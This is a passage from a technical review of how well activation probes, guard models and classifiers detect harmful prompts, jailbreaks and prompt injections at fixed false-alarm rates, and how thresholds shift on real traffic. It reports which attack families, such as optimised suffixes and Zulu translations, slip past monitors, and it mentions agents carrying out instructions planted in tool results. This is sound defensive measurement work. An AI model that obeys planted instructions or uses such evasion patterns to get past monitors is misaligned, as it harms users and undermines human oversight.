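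For Latent Guard applied just before the reply, the medians are r = 0.32, h(ref) = 0.94 and h(ans) = 0.18. Missing 6% of the refused prompts loses 0.32 × 0.06, or about 2 percentage points. Catching 18% of the answered prompts adds 0.68 × 0.18, or about 12 points, so the net gain is about 10 points.

That figure is only an illustration, because the three medians can come from different models. The median of the 15 measured gains is 7.4 points. For a single model, the formula is exact apart from rounding. Gemma 3 12B refused 32.5% of the harmful prompts, and the detector caught 95% of those and 24% of the rest, a gain of about 15 points over the model's own refusals. Llama 3 8B refused 63.7%, which left fewer answered prompts to catch. The detector caught 88% of the refused prompts and 12% of the answered ones, a loss of 3 points.

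### Why the 44% probably reflects the refusal decision

Any gain over refusal must come from prompts labelled "answered", but Mishra and colleagues assigned that label whenever a search of the reply found no refusal phrases. In an audit of 135 "answered" replies from three models, a language model judged that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that used wording not on the phrase list. Some of the 12-point gain therefore comes from refusals that the search missed.

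This alone doesn't show that the detector is copying the model's decision. Llama Guard 3 caught 19% of the answered prompts without any access to the chat models. The researchers' better evidence comes from prompts on which two chat models disagree. For models A and B, they took the prompts that exactly one of them refused and calculated:

Π = (ROC-AUC of A's detector for A's refusals) + (ROC-AUC of B's detector for B's refusals) − 1

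A positive Π means each detector follows its own model's decisions. If both detectors gave every prompt the same score, Π would be 0, because a ROC-AUC of 0.7 for A's refusals would mean 0.3 for B's. On the reworded prompts, Latent Guard had a median Π of 0.05 at the end of the user's text and 0.42 just before the reply. The median was 0.49 for the model's own probability of starting its reply with a refusal.

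Among the 38 activation-based detectors, median gains were at most 3 points for those with a Π of 0.18 or less and 4 to 10 points for those with a Π of 0.25 or more. No detector had a Π between 0.18 and 0.25.

Two other results support the same explanation. Directions built to predict refusal caught 40% to 45% of the harmful prompts, about the same as Latent Guard. Linear probes at the position just before the reply also got worse when trained on more prompts labelled for harm. Their gain over refusal was 8.2 points with 200 training prompts, 3.2 with 1,000 and −2.5 with 4,000, while Π fell from 0.25 to 0.12. If the probes had been detecting harm independently, more harm labels should have helped.

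The evidence is incomplete, because the audit covered answered replies in general, not specifically those that Latent Guard flagged. The researchers also read the openings of 12 flagged replies, and in three or four of them the model complied outright. Judging every reply in full, instead of searching it for phrases, would show how much of the gain is real.

The reworded prompts contain enough information for a better detector. Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability, caught 66.8% of them at the same false-alarm rates, and 52% of the answered ones. Its developer, TypeSafe, has not published the model's size or training data, and each prompt requires a call to an outside service.

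### How the benign prompts change the result

The thresholds so far allow for false alarms on both kinds of benign prompt. Mishra and colleagues repeated the comparison using each kind alone. The median gains over refusal, in percentage points, were:

| Detector | Both kinds | Jailbreak-style only | Alarming words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, end of the user's text | −10.2 | −13.8 | −2.2 |
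| Latent Guard, just before the reply | +7.4 | +9.5 | +11.4 |
| Linear probe, end of the user's text | −2.0 | −7.9 | +47.1 |
| Linear probe, just before the reply | −2.5 | −11.3 | +50.4 |
| Sentence embeddings, neural network | +1.2 | +0.8 | +3.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | +6.8 | +6.4 | +3.1 |

The linear probes, trained on 4,000 prompts, look excellent when false alarms are measured only on harmless requests that contain alarming words. Their harmless training prompts came largely from over-refusal benchmarks, which include many such requests. This explains at most part of the result, because the embedding classifier trained on the same prompts and gained only 3.4 points. The activations seem to carry some information about alarming words that the embeddings lack.

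However, at the threshold that produced the +47.1, the probe flagged 59% of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts, while the models refused 4% of them. An operator whose users never send such prompts might accept this, but the advantage disappears on mixed traffic.

Using easy benign prompts overstates detectors' performance even more. The researchers also set thresholds so that each detector flagged ordinary harmless prompts as often as the model refused them (about 1%). The linear probe at the end of the text then caught 72% of the persuasive and 79% of the jailbreak-style harmful prompts that the models had answered, but it also flagged 35% of the benign reworded prompts. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) similarly found that probes transferred across languages almost perfectly when the benign prompts were easy, but much less well when they were hard.

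Even with a well-chosen set of benign prompts, the false-alarm rate can be fixed only approximately. If a detector raises 24 false alarms on 536 benign prompts, its measured rate is 4.5%, but the 95% interval for the underlying rate is about 3.0% to 6.6%.

### Probes and guard models

Fomin trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, tested it only on datasets left out of its training data, and compared it with existing detectors. At a threshold of 0.9, the probe flagged 3.7% of benign prompts, close to the 3.0% for Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3 detected 97.4% of direct harmful requests, compared with 64.7% for the probe. The probe detected more jailbreaks, 59.5% compared with 28.9%.

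Fomin then matched the rates exactly, adding Prompt Guard 2, Meta's small classifier for jailbreaks and injections, and Llama 3.1 8B as a judge:

| Detector | False-alarm rate | Direct requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% |
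| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% |

When the allowed false-alarm rate drops from 3.0% to 0.4%, the probe's jailbreak detection rate falls from 55.6% to 20.4%, and it no longer leads the guard models on jailbreaks and injections. Fomin's summary that probes lead all three competitors on indirect attacks is therefore wrong for Prompt Guard 2.

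The comparison is also uneven because Fomin kept the tested dataset out of the probe's training, while Meta trained Llama Guard 3 on its own examples of direct harmful requests. Some of the guard's 33-point lead on those requests probably comes from having trained on similar harms. The benign prompts were ordinary instructions and emails, so the 3.0% false-alarm rate is also weak evidence of the rate on harmless questions about dangerous topics.

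The wording of the harmful requests can reverse a ranking too. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* set seven detectors to flag 1% of 10,000 benign prompts from real chats, then tested them on blunt and indirect versions of 647 harmful requests. On the blunt versions, Llama Guard 3 caught 94% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught 76%, the lowest of the seven. On the indirect versions, gpt-oss-safeguard caught the most, 59%, and Llama Guard 3 caught the least, 15%. The three activation-based detectors caught 43% to 45% of the indirect versions.

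The same study shows why combinations of detectors also need to be compared at the same false-alarm rate. It counted requests that the chat model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. The best single detector missed 153 of these 344 requests, and the best pair missed 108. But the pair had a higher false-alarm rate, 1.8%, because it flagged a prompt whenever either detector did. At that rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. When such pairs were limited to a combined false-alarm rate of 1%, none beat the best single detector.

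### What a comparison by harm category would add

These studies vary the wording or source of the prompts, but none compares detectors at the same false-alarm rate on a harm category left out of training. Fomin's 97.4% and 63.9% combine every kind of direct request, so the guard's lead could be similar for all harms or come mostly from a few. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* divides its results into eight groups of harms, but it leaves no group out of training, and it reports how much more often detectors caught refused requests than answered ones instead of detection rates.

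A tester could fill this gap by training a probe, a TF-IDF classifier and an embedding classifier on the same prompts, with malware requests left out. The tester would set each detector's threshold to flag the same share of benign prompts, then compare the shares of malware requests caught. In an invented example, the probe and the TF-IDF classifier both catch 65% of malware requests when malware is in training. When it is left out, the probe catches 55% and the TF-IDF classifier 20%. That result would mean the activations help the probe detect a harm it wasn't trained on.

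The tester should run this comparison twice, once with benign prompts from general traffic and once with harmless questions about malware, because the probes' results above depended heavily on the choice of benign prompts.

JailbreakBench's ten benign prompts per category are far too few to compare detectors at a 1% false-alarm rate. Getting 24 false alarms at that rate, as in Mishra and colleagues' test, takes 2,400 benign prompts. The comparison needs fewer harmful prompts. For example, if one detector catches 15 out of 100 malware requests that another misses, and misses 5 that the other catches, it leads by 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 18.5 points.

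Llama Guard 3 and a chat model's own refusals could serve only as reference points, since the tester can't remove malware from their training.

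## Setting a threshold that holds on real traffic

Comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate can show which is better, but the operator still has to choose a rate and find a threshold that produces it on real traffic. The right rate depends on how common harmful requests are and how much worse it is to answer a harmful request than to refuse a harmless one.

### Weighing missed harms against false refusals

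As before, π is the share of requests that are harmful, and d(t) and a(t) are the detection and false-alarm rates, here at threshold t. If answering a harmful request costs C(miss) and refusing a harmless one costs C(refuse), then:

expected cost per request = π × (1 − d(t)) × C(miss) + (1 − π) × a(t) × C(refuse)

The best threshold is the one with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 0.1% of them harmful, and can choose between two thresholds (the rates are invented):

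| Choice | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Strict threshold: 60% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 600 | 400 | 999 |
| Loose threshold: 80% detection, 1% false alarms | 800 | 200 | 9,990 |

At the loose threshold, the service refuses about 10,000 harmless requests to catch 800 harmful ones, or 12.5 for each. Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one catches 200 more harmful requests but adds 8,991 false refusals, or 45 for each extra catch. The loose threshold is therefore better only if missing a harmful request is at least 45 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. If it is between 1.7 and 45 times as bad, the strict threshold is better, and below 1.7 the service would do better with no detector.

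If a detector's scores were accurate probabilities of harm, the operator could skip this search and flag any request with a score above C(refuse) / (C(refuse) + C(miss)). Scores are rarely that accurate on real traffic. A detector trained on equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts might give a request a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1 that it is harmful. If only one request in a thousand is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%.

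Developers seldom publish how heavily they weight each kind of error. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It describes activation probes that a Google DeepMind team trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of its error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions.

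These weights apply to rates, so they already include a judgement about how rare attacks are. In the notation above, a ratio of 5 to 50 means that πC(miss) is a tenth of (1 − π)C(refuse). Missing an attack is then as bad as about 100 false refusals if one request in a thousand is an attack, and as bad as about 1,000 false refusals if one in ten thousand is. The weight of 2 did not affect the threshold, because the validation data contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks. In the final test, the probe the team selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, but 6.7% of harmless security questions and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

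Many researchers avoid assigning weights to missed harmful requests and false alarms by setting a false-alarm budget, such as 1%, and using the lowest threshold that stays within it. This requires only benign prompts, so a tester can set the threshold for a held-out-category test without harmful examples from any category.

### When the benign prompts change

A budget of 5% on one set of benign prompts can turn into 20% on another. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured this with five jailbreak detectors on four chat models. They first set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then applied it to harmless prompts that real users had typed, from the ToxicChat collection. They also set thresholds on ToxicChat itself, using separate prompts for setting and testing. The results for Llama 2 7B were:

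| Detector | False alarms on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK (compares activations with a bank of known prompts) | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe (compares gradients) | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect (looks for signs of refusal in activations) | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
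| Windowed perplexity (looks for improbable text) | 16.2% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

MTK detected 96.5% of harmful requests, but its false-alarm rate was nearly five times the intended rate. Across the four models, its false-alarm rate on ToxicChat ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%. A threshold based on 200 prompts is imprecise, and chance alone could raise a 5% false-alarm rate to about 9%, so the two figures of 7.8% are weak evidence of a problem. The other figures are too high to be explained by chance alone.

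MTK and the linear probe had Dolly prompts in their reference or training data, so other Dolly prompts scored unusually low and the resulting threshold was too low. That can't be the whole cause, because GradSafe and windowed perplexity also exceeded 5% on ToxicChat with all four models. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, another collection of real conversations, although the match still wasn't exact.

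Prompt length can upset a threshold too. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code:

| Probe | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages its scores over the whole prompt | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Takes the highest point of a moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
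| Takes the highest single score for each of 20 learned features | 1.12% | 82.1% | 0% |
| Takes the highest average over any ten tokens (selected) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

Averaging token scores over a long prompt dilutes a short attack until the probe misses it. Taking the maximum instead makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, because they contain more harmless tokens that might score high. All four probes performed similarly on short ordinary prompts, so testing on those alone would not have revealed these problems to the developers.

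### High ROC-AUC with few attacks caught

After Tehabsim and colleagues reset the thresholds on real-user prompts, false alarms fell close to the 5% budget, but detection became very uneven. For MTK on Llama 2, the twelve attack families included:

| Attack family | ROC-AUC | Caught at the 5% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks collected from real users (IJP) | 0.981 | 96.3% |
| Evolved jailbreak templates (AutoDAN) | 0.969 | 93.6% |
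| A template with an optimised suffix (SAA) | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| Requests refined by another language model (PAIR) | 0.936 | 76.8% |
| Requests translated into Zulu | 0.902 | 3.4% |

SAA had a higher ROC-AUC than PAIR, but the detector caught a far smaller share of SAA prompts. If every prompt in a family scores higher than exactly 94% of benign prompts, the ROC-AUC is 0.94, but a threshold that flags the top 5% of benign prompts catches none of the family. SAA came close to this pattern. When the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, the share of SAA prompts caught jumped from 11.4% to 100%. These prompts all contain the same request and differ mainly in the suffix, which helps explain why their scores are so close together. However, a version with 850 different requests had almost the same detection rate, 11.2%.

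At a 1% budget, detection was poor almost everywhere. Among detectors that used a model's internals, the linear probe on Llama 3 did best, catching an average of 41.6% across the twelve families. MTK on the same model caught 17.4%, even though it had the highest average ROC-AUC in the study, 0.962.

Adding examples of a missed family can improve detection of that family but worsen detection of others. In one test, 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts were replaced with SAA-style ones and the threshold was reset. On Llama 3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, SAA detection also fell, and the average for the others dropped from 47.2% to 9.5%. A company that adds training examples for a new harm category should retest its old categories at the new threshold.

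In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) found an even wider gap in monitors for AI agents. The monitor had to predict whether an agent would carry out an instruction planted in a tool result. The agent attempted each case up to ten times. One activation probe ranked individual attempts with a ROC-AUC of 0.922, but at its 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once.

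The ROC-AUC and the detection figure measure different things, which explains part of the gap. Gao's false-alarm limit applied to whole cases, and an alarm on any safe attempt made the whole case count as a false alarm. If a monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it raises at least one false alarm in 40% of cases with ten safe attempts. Keeping the rate for whole cases at 5% requires a much stricter threshold. An operator whose detector checks every message in a conversation has the same problem, since a 1% false-alarm rate per message could interrupt nearly 10% of ten-message conversations.

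### How many benign cases a guarantee needs

If a detector's true false-alarm rate is α, the chance that it flags none of m independent benign cases is (1 − α)^m. To rule out a rate of α or more with 95% confidence, this chance has to be 5% or less, so:

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

| False-alarm rate to rule out | Benign cases needed, with none flagged |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
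| 0.1% | 2,995 |

In a test of web-browsing agents, Gao had 23 independent benign cases for setting thresholds, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5% or 10%. Even with no false alarms in 23 cases, the true rate could be as high as about 12% (the one-sided 95% limit; a two-sided 95% interval would extend to about 15%). The procedure therefore set no usable threshold, and the monitor flagged nothing. Gao reports this as an abstention because a false-alarm rate of 0% would have looked like a success.

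The table gives minimum sample sizes. With a sample that small, the threshold has to be set at the highest benign score, so the detector misses more harmful requests. With a larger sample, some benign cases can score above the threshold. By Gao's calculation, a 5% guarantee allows one flagged benign case out of 100, or 11 out of 372. It would allow four of the 200 Dolly prompts that Tehabsim and colleagues used, but a threshold at the 95th percentile flags ten.

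A threshold's guarantee covers only cases like those used to set it, even when the sample is large enough. For the planted-instruction test, Gao used 100 benign cases to set thresholds that should have kept false alarms below 10% with 95% confidence. Three other monitors, one of which used only the visible text, then flagged 18.7% to 20.0% of the 75 benign test cases. The monitor that flagged 18.7% would have had about a 0.2% chance of flagging that many or more if the test cases had come from the same population as the calibration cases. The two sets evidently differed, although Gao had planned both in advance from the same benchmark.

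### Thresholds tuned on known attacks

Some developers tune a threshold on both harmful and benign prompts, but it may not suit attacks absent from the tuning data. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, tested this on five families of optimised suffixes. Their detector tracks how uncertain a chat model is about each next word and flags a prompt when the uncertainty stays high. They set the threshold to maximise F1 on four families plus benign prompts, then applied it to the fifth family.

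With the detector at its most sensitive setting, F1 was between 0.81 and 0.86 when every family supplied tuning prompts. On the held-out families it averaged only 0.51, although ROC-AUC still averaged 0.90. Much of the drop in F1 probably comes from the different mix of prompts, though the threshold may also have failed to transfer. The full test had 1,012 attacks and 1,012 benign prompts, while a single family had between 100 and 312 attacks. A detector with 85% detection and 20% false alarms would have an F1 of 0.83 on the full test, but 0.59 on 200 attacks with the same benign prompts. Detection and false-alarm rates for each held-out family would separate the two causes.

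Maximising F1 also implicitly sets how much weight false alarms get relative to missed attacks. On a test set that is half attacks, the threshold that maximises F1 allows many false alarms, so it would be much too low for traffic in which one request in a thousand is harmful.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) reports detection at false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, which is more useful to an operator. A fine-tuned RoBERTa text classifier caught 55%, 96% and 98% of attacks at these rates on new prompts from its training sources. It caught 44%, 58% and 63% when tested on HarmBench attacks and Alpaca instructions, which were not in its training data. The choice of rate also affects which detector looks best. DeBERTa, another classifier, had the highest F1 on the HarmBench and Alpaca test, but it caught 34% of attacks at the 1% rate, compared with 46%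 for RoBERTa combined with hand-written rules.

Akinrele and Gowda took these rates from each test set's own ROC curve, which amounts to setting the threshold with the benign test prompts. The rates therefore show what each detector could catch if the operator found exactly the right threshold. The test on familiar sources also had only 40 benign prompts, so a single false alarm would give a false alarm rate of 2.5%, and detection "at 1%" means detection with no false alarms.

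### What developers report about deployed detectors

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version of Anthropic's classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly sampled Claude.ai conversations. That is about 19 more refusals, and a rough 95% interval for the increase is 0.23 to 0.59 points.

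In the successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a probe on the chat model's activations screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% to a second classifier that uses more compute. A false alarm by the probe only triggers a second check, so the probe's threshold can be low. The final decision uses a weighted average of the two scores. In December 2025, the team ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of requests.

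Most of the large improvement on 0.38% that Cunningham and colleagues report came before the final design. In their own table, their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and two intermediate versions refused 0.038% and 0.036%. The final design's clearer advantages are that it needs 3.5% of the older version's computation and that testers found fewer ways past it.

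The team had set the thresholds of the three earlier versions to refuse about 0.1% of WildChat, but the same table shows that all three refused less than that on production traffic. One possible reason is that WildChat contains more suspicious requests than Anthropic's traffic does.

Like the malware analysts in the earlier example, scientists may face a much higher rate than the 0.05% average. Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

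Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed probes now running in Gemini, but their published error rates come from test sets. The selected probe missed 8.6% of short attacks and 42.5% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

### What traffic data cannot show

A flag rate combines correct detections with false alarms:

flag rate = πd + (1 − π)a

An operator who measures a flag rate of 0.05% knows that false alarms make up at most 0.05% of traffic, but can't tell from that figure what share of harmful requests the detector catches. If 0.05% of requests were harmful, a perfect detector would have that flag rate, but so could one that flagged only harmless requests.

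Reviewing the flagged requests shows how many harmful ones the detector caught, but calculating the detection rate also requires knowing how many it missed. In the earlier example, the loose threshold lets through about 989,000 requests, 200 of them harmful. A random sample of 5,000 of these requests would contain one harmful request on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. Reviewing only requests that scored just below the threshold would find misses faster, but it would overlook new kinds of harm that the detector scores very low.

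The share of requests that are harmful is uncertain and depends on how "harmful" is defined. Alshaalan and Rodrigues cite a range of 3% to 10% for toxic or unsafe inputs in large deployment logs, far more than the 0.1% in the example. Requests for help with a nerve agent are presumably much rarer than 0.1%.

Unlabelled harmful requests can also distort the threshold. Suppose an operator assumes that all traffic is harmless and sets the threshold to flag 0.1% of it. If 0.1% of requests are in fact harmful and the detector catches 80% of them, they make up four fifths of the flagged requests. The false-alarm rate is then only 0.02%, so the threshold is stricter than the operator intended. If the threshold flags 1% of traffic instead, the effect is small.

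Because of these limits, developers measure detection on prompts written for testing. Anthropic's testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. Their attacks targeted eight questions about the weapons that the classifiers were built to cover, so the result provides little evidence about other harm categories.
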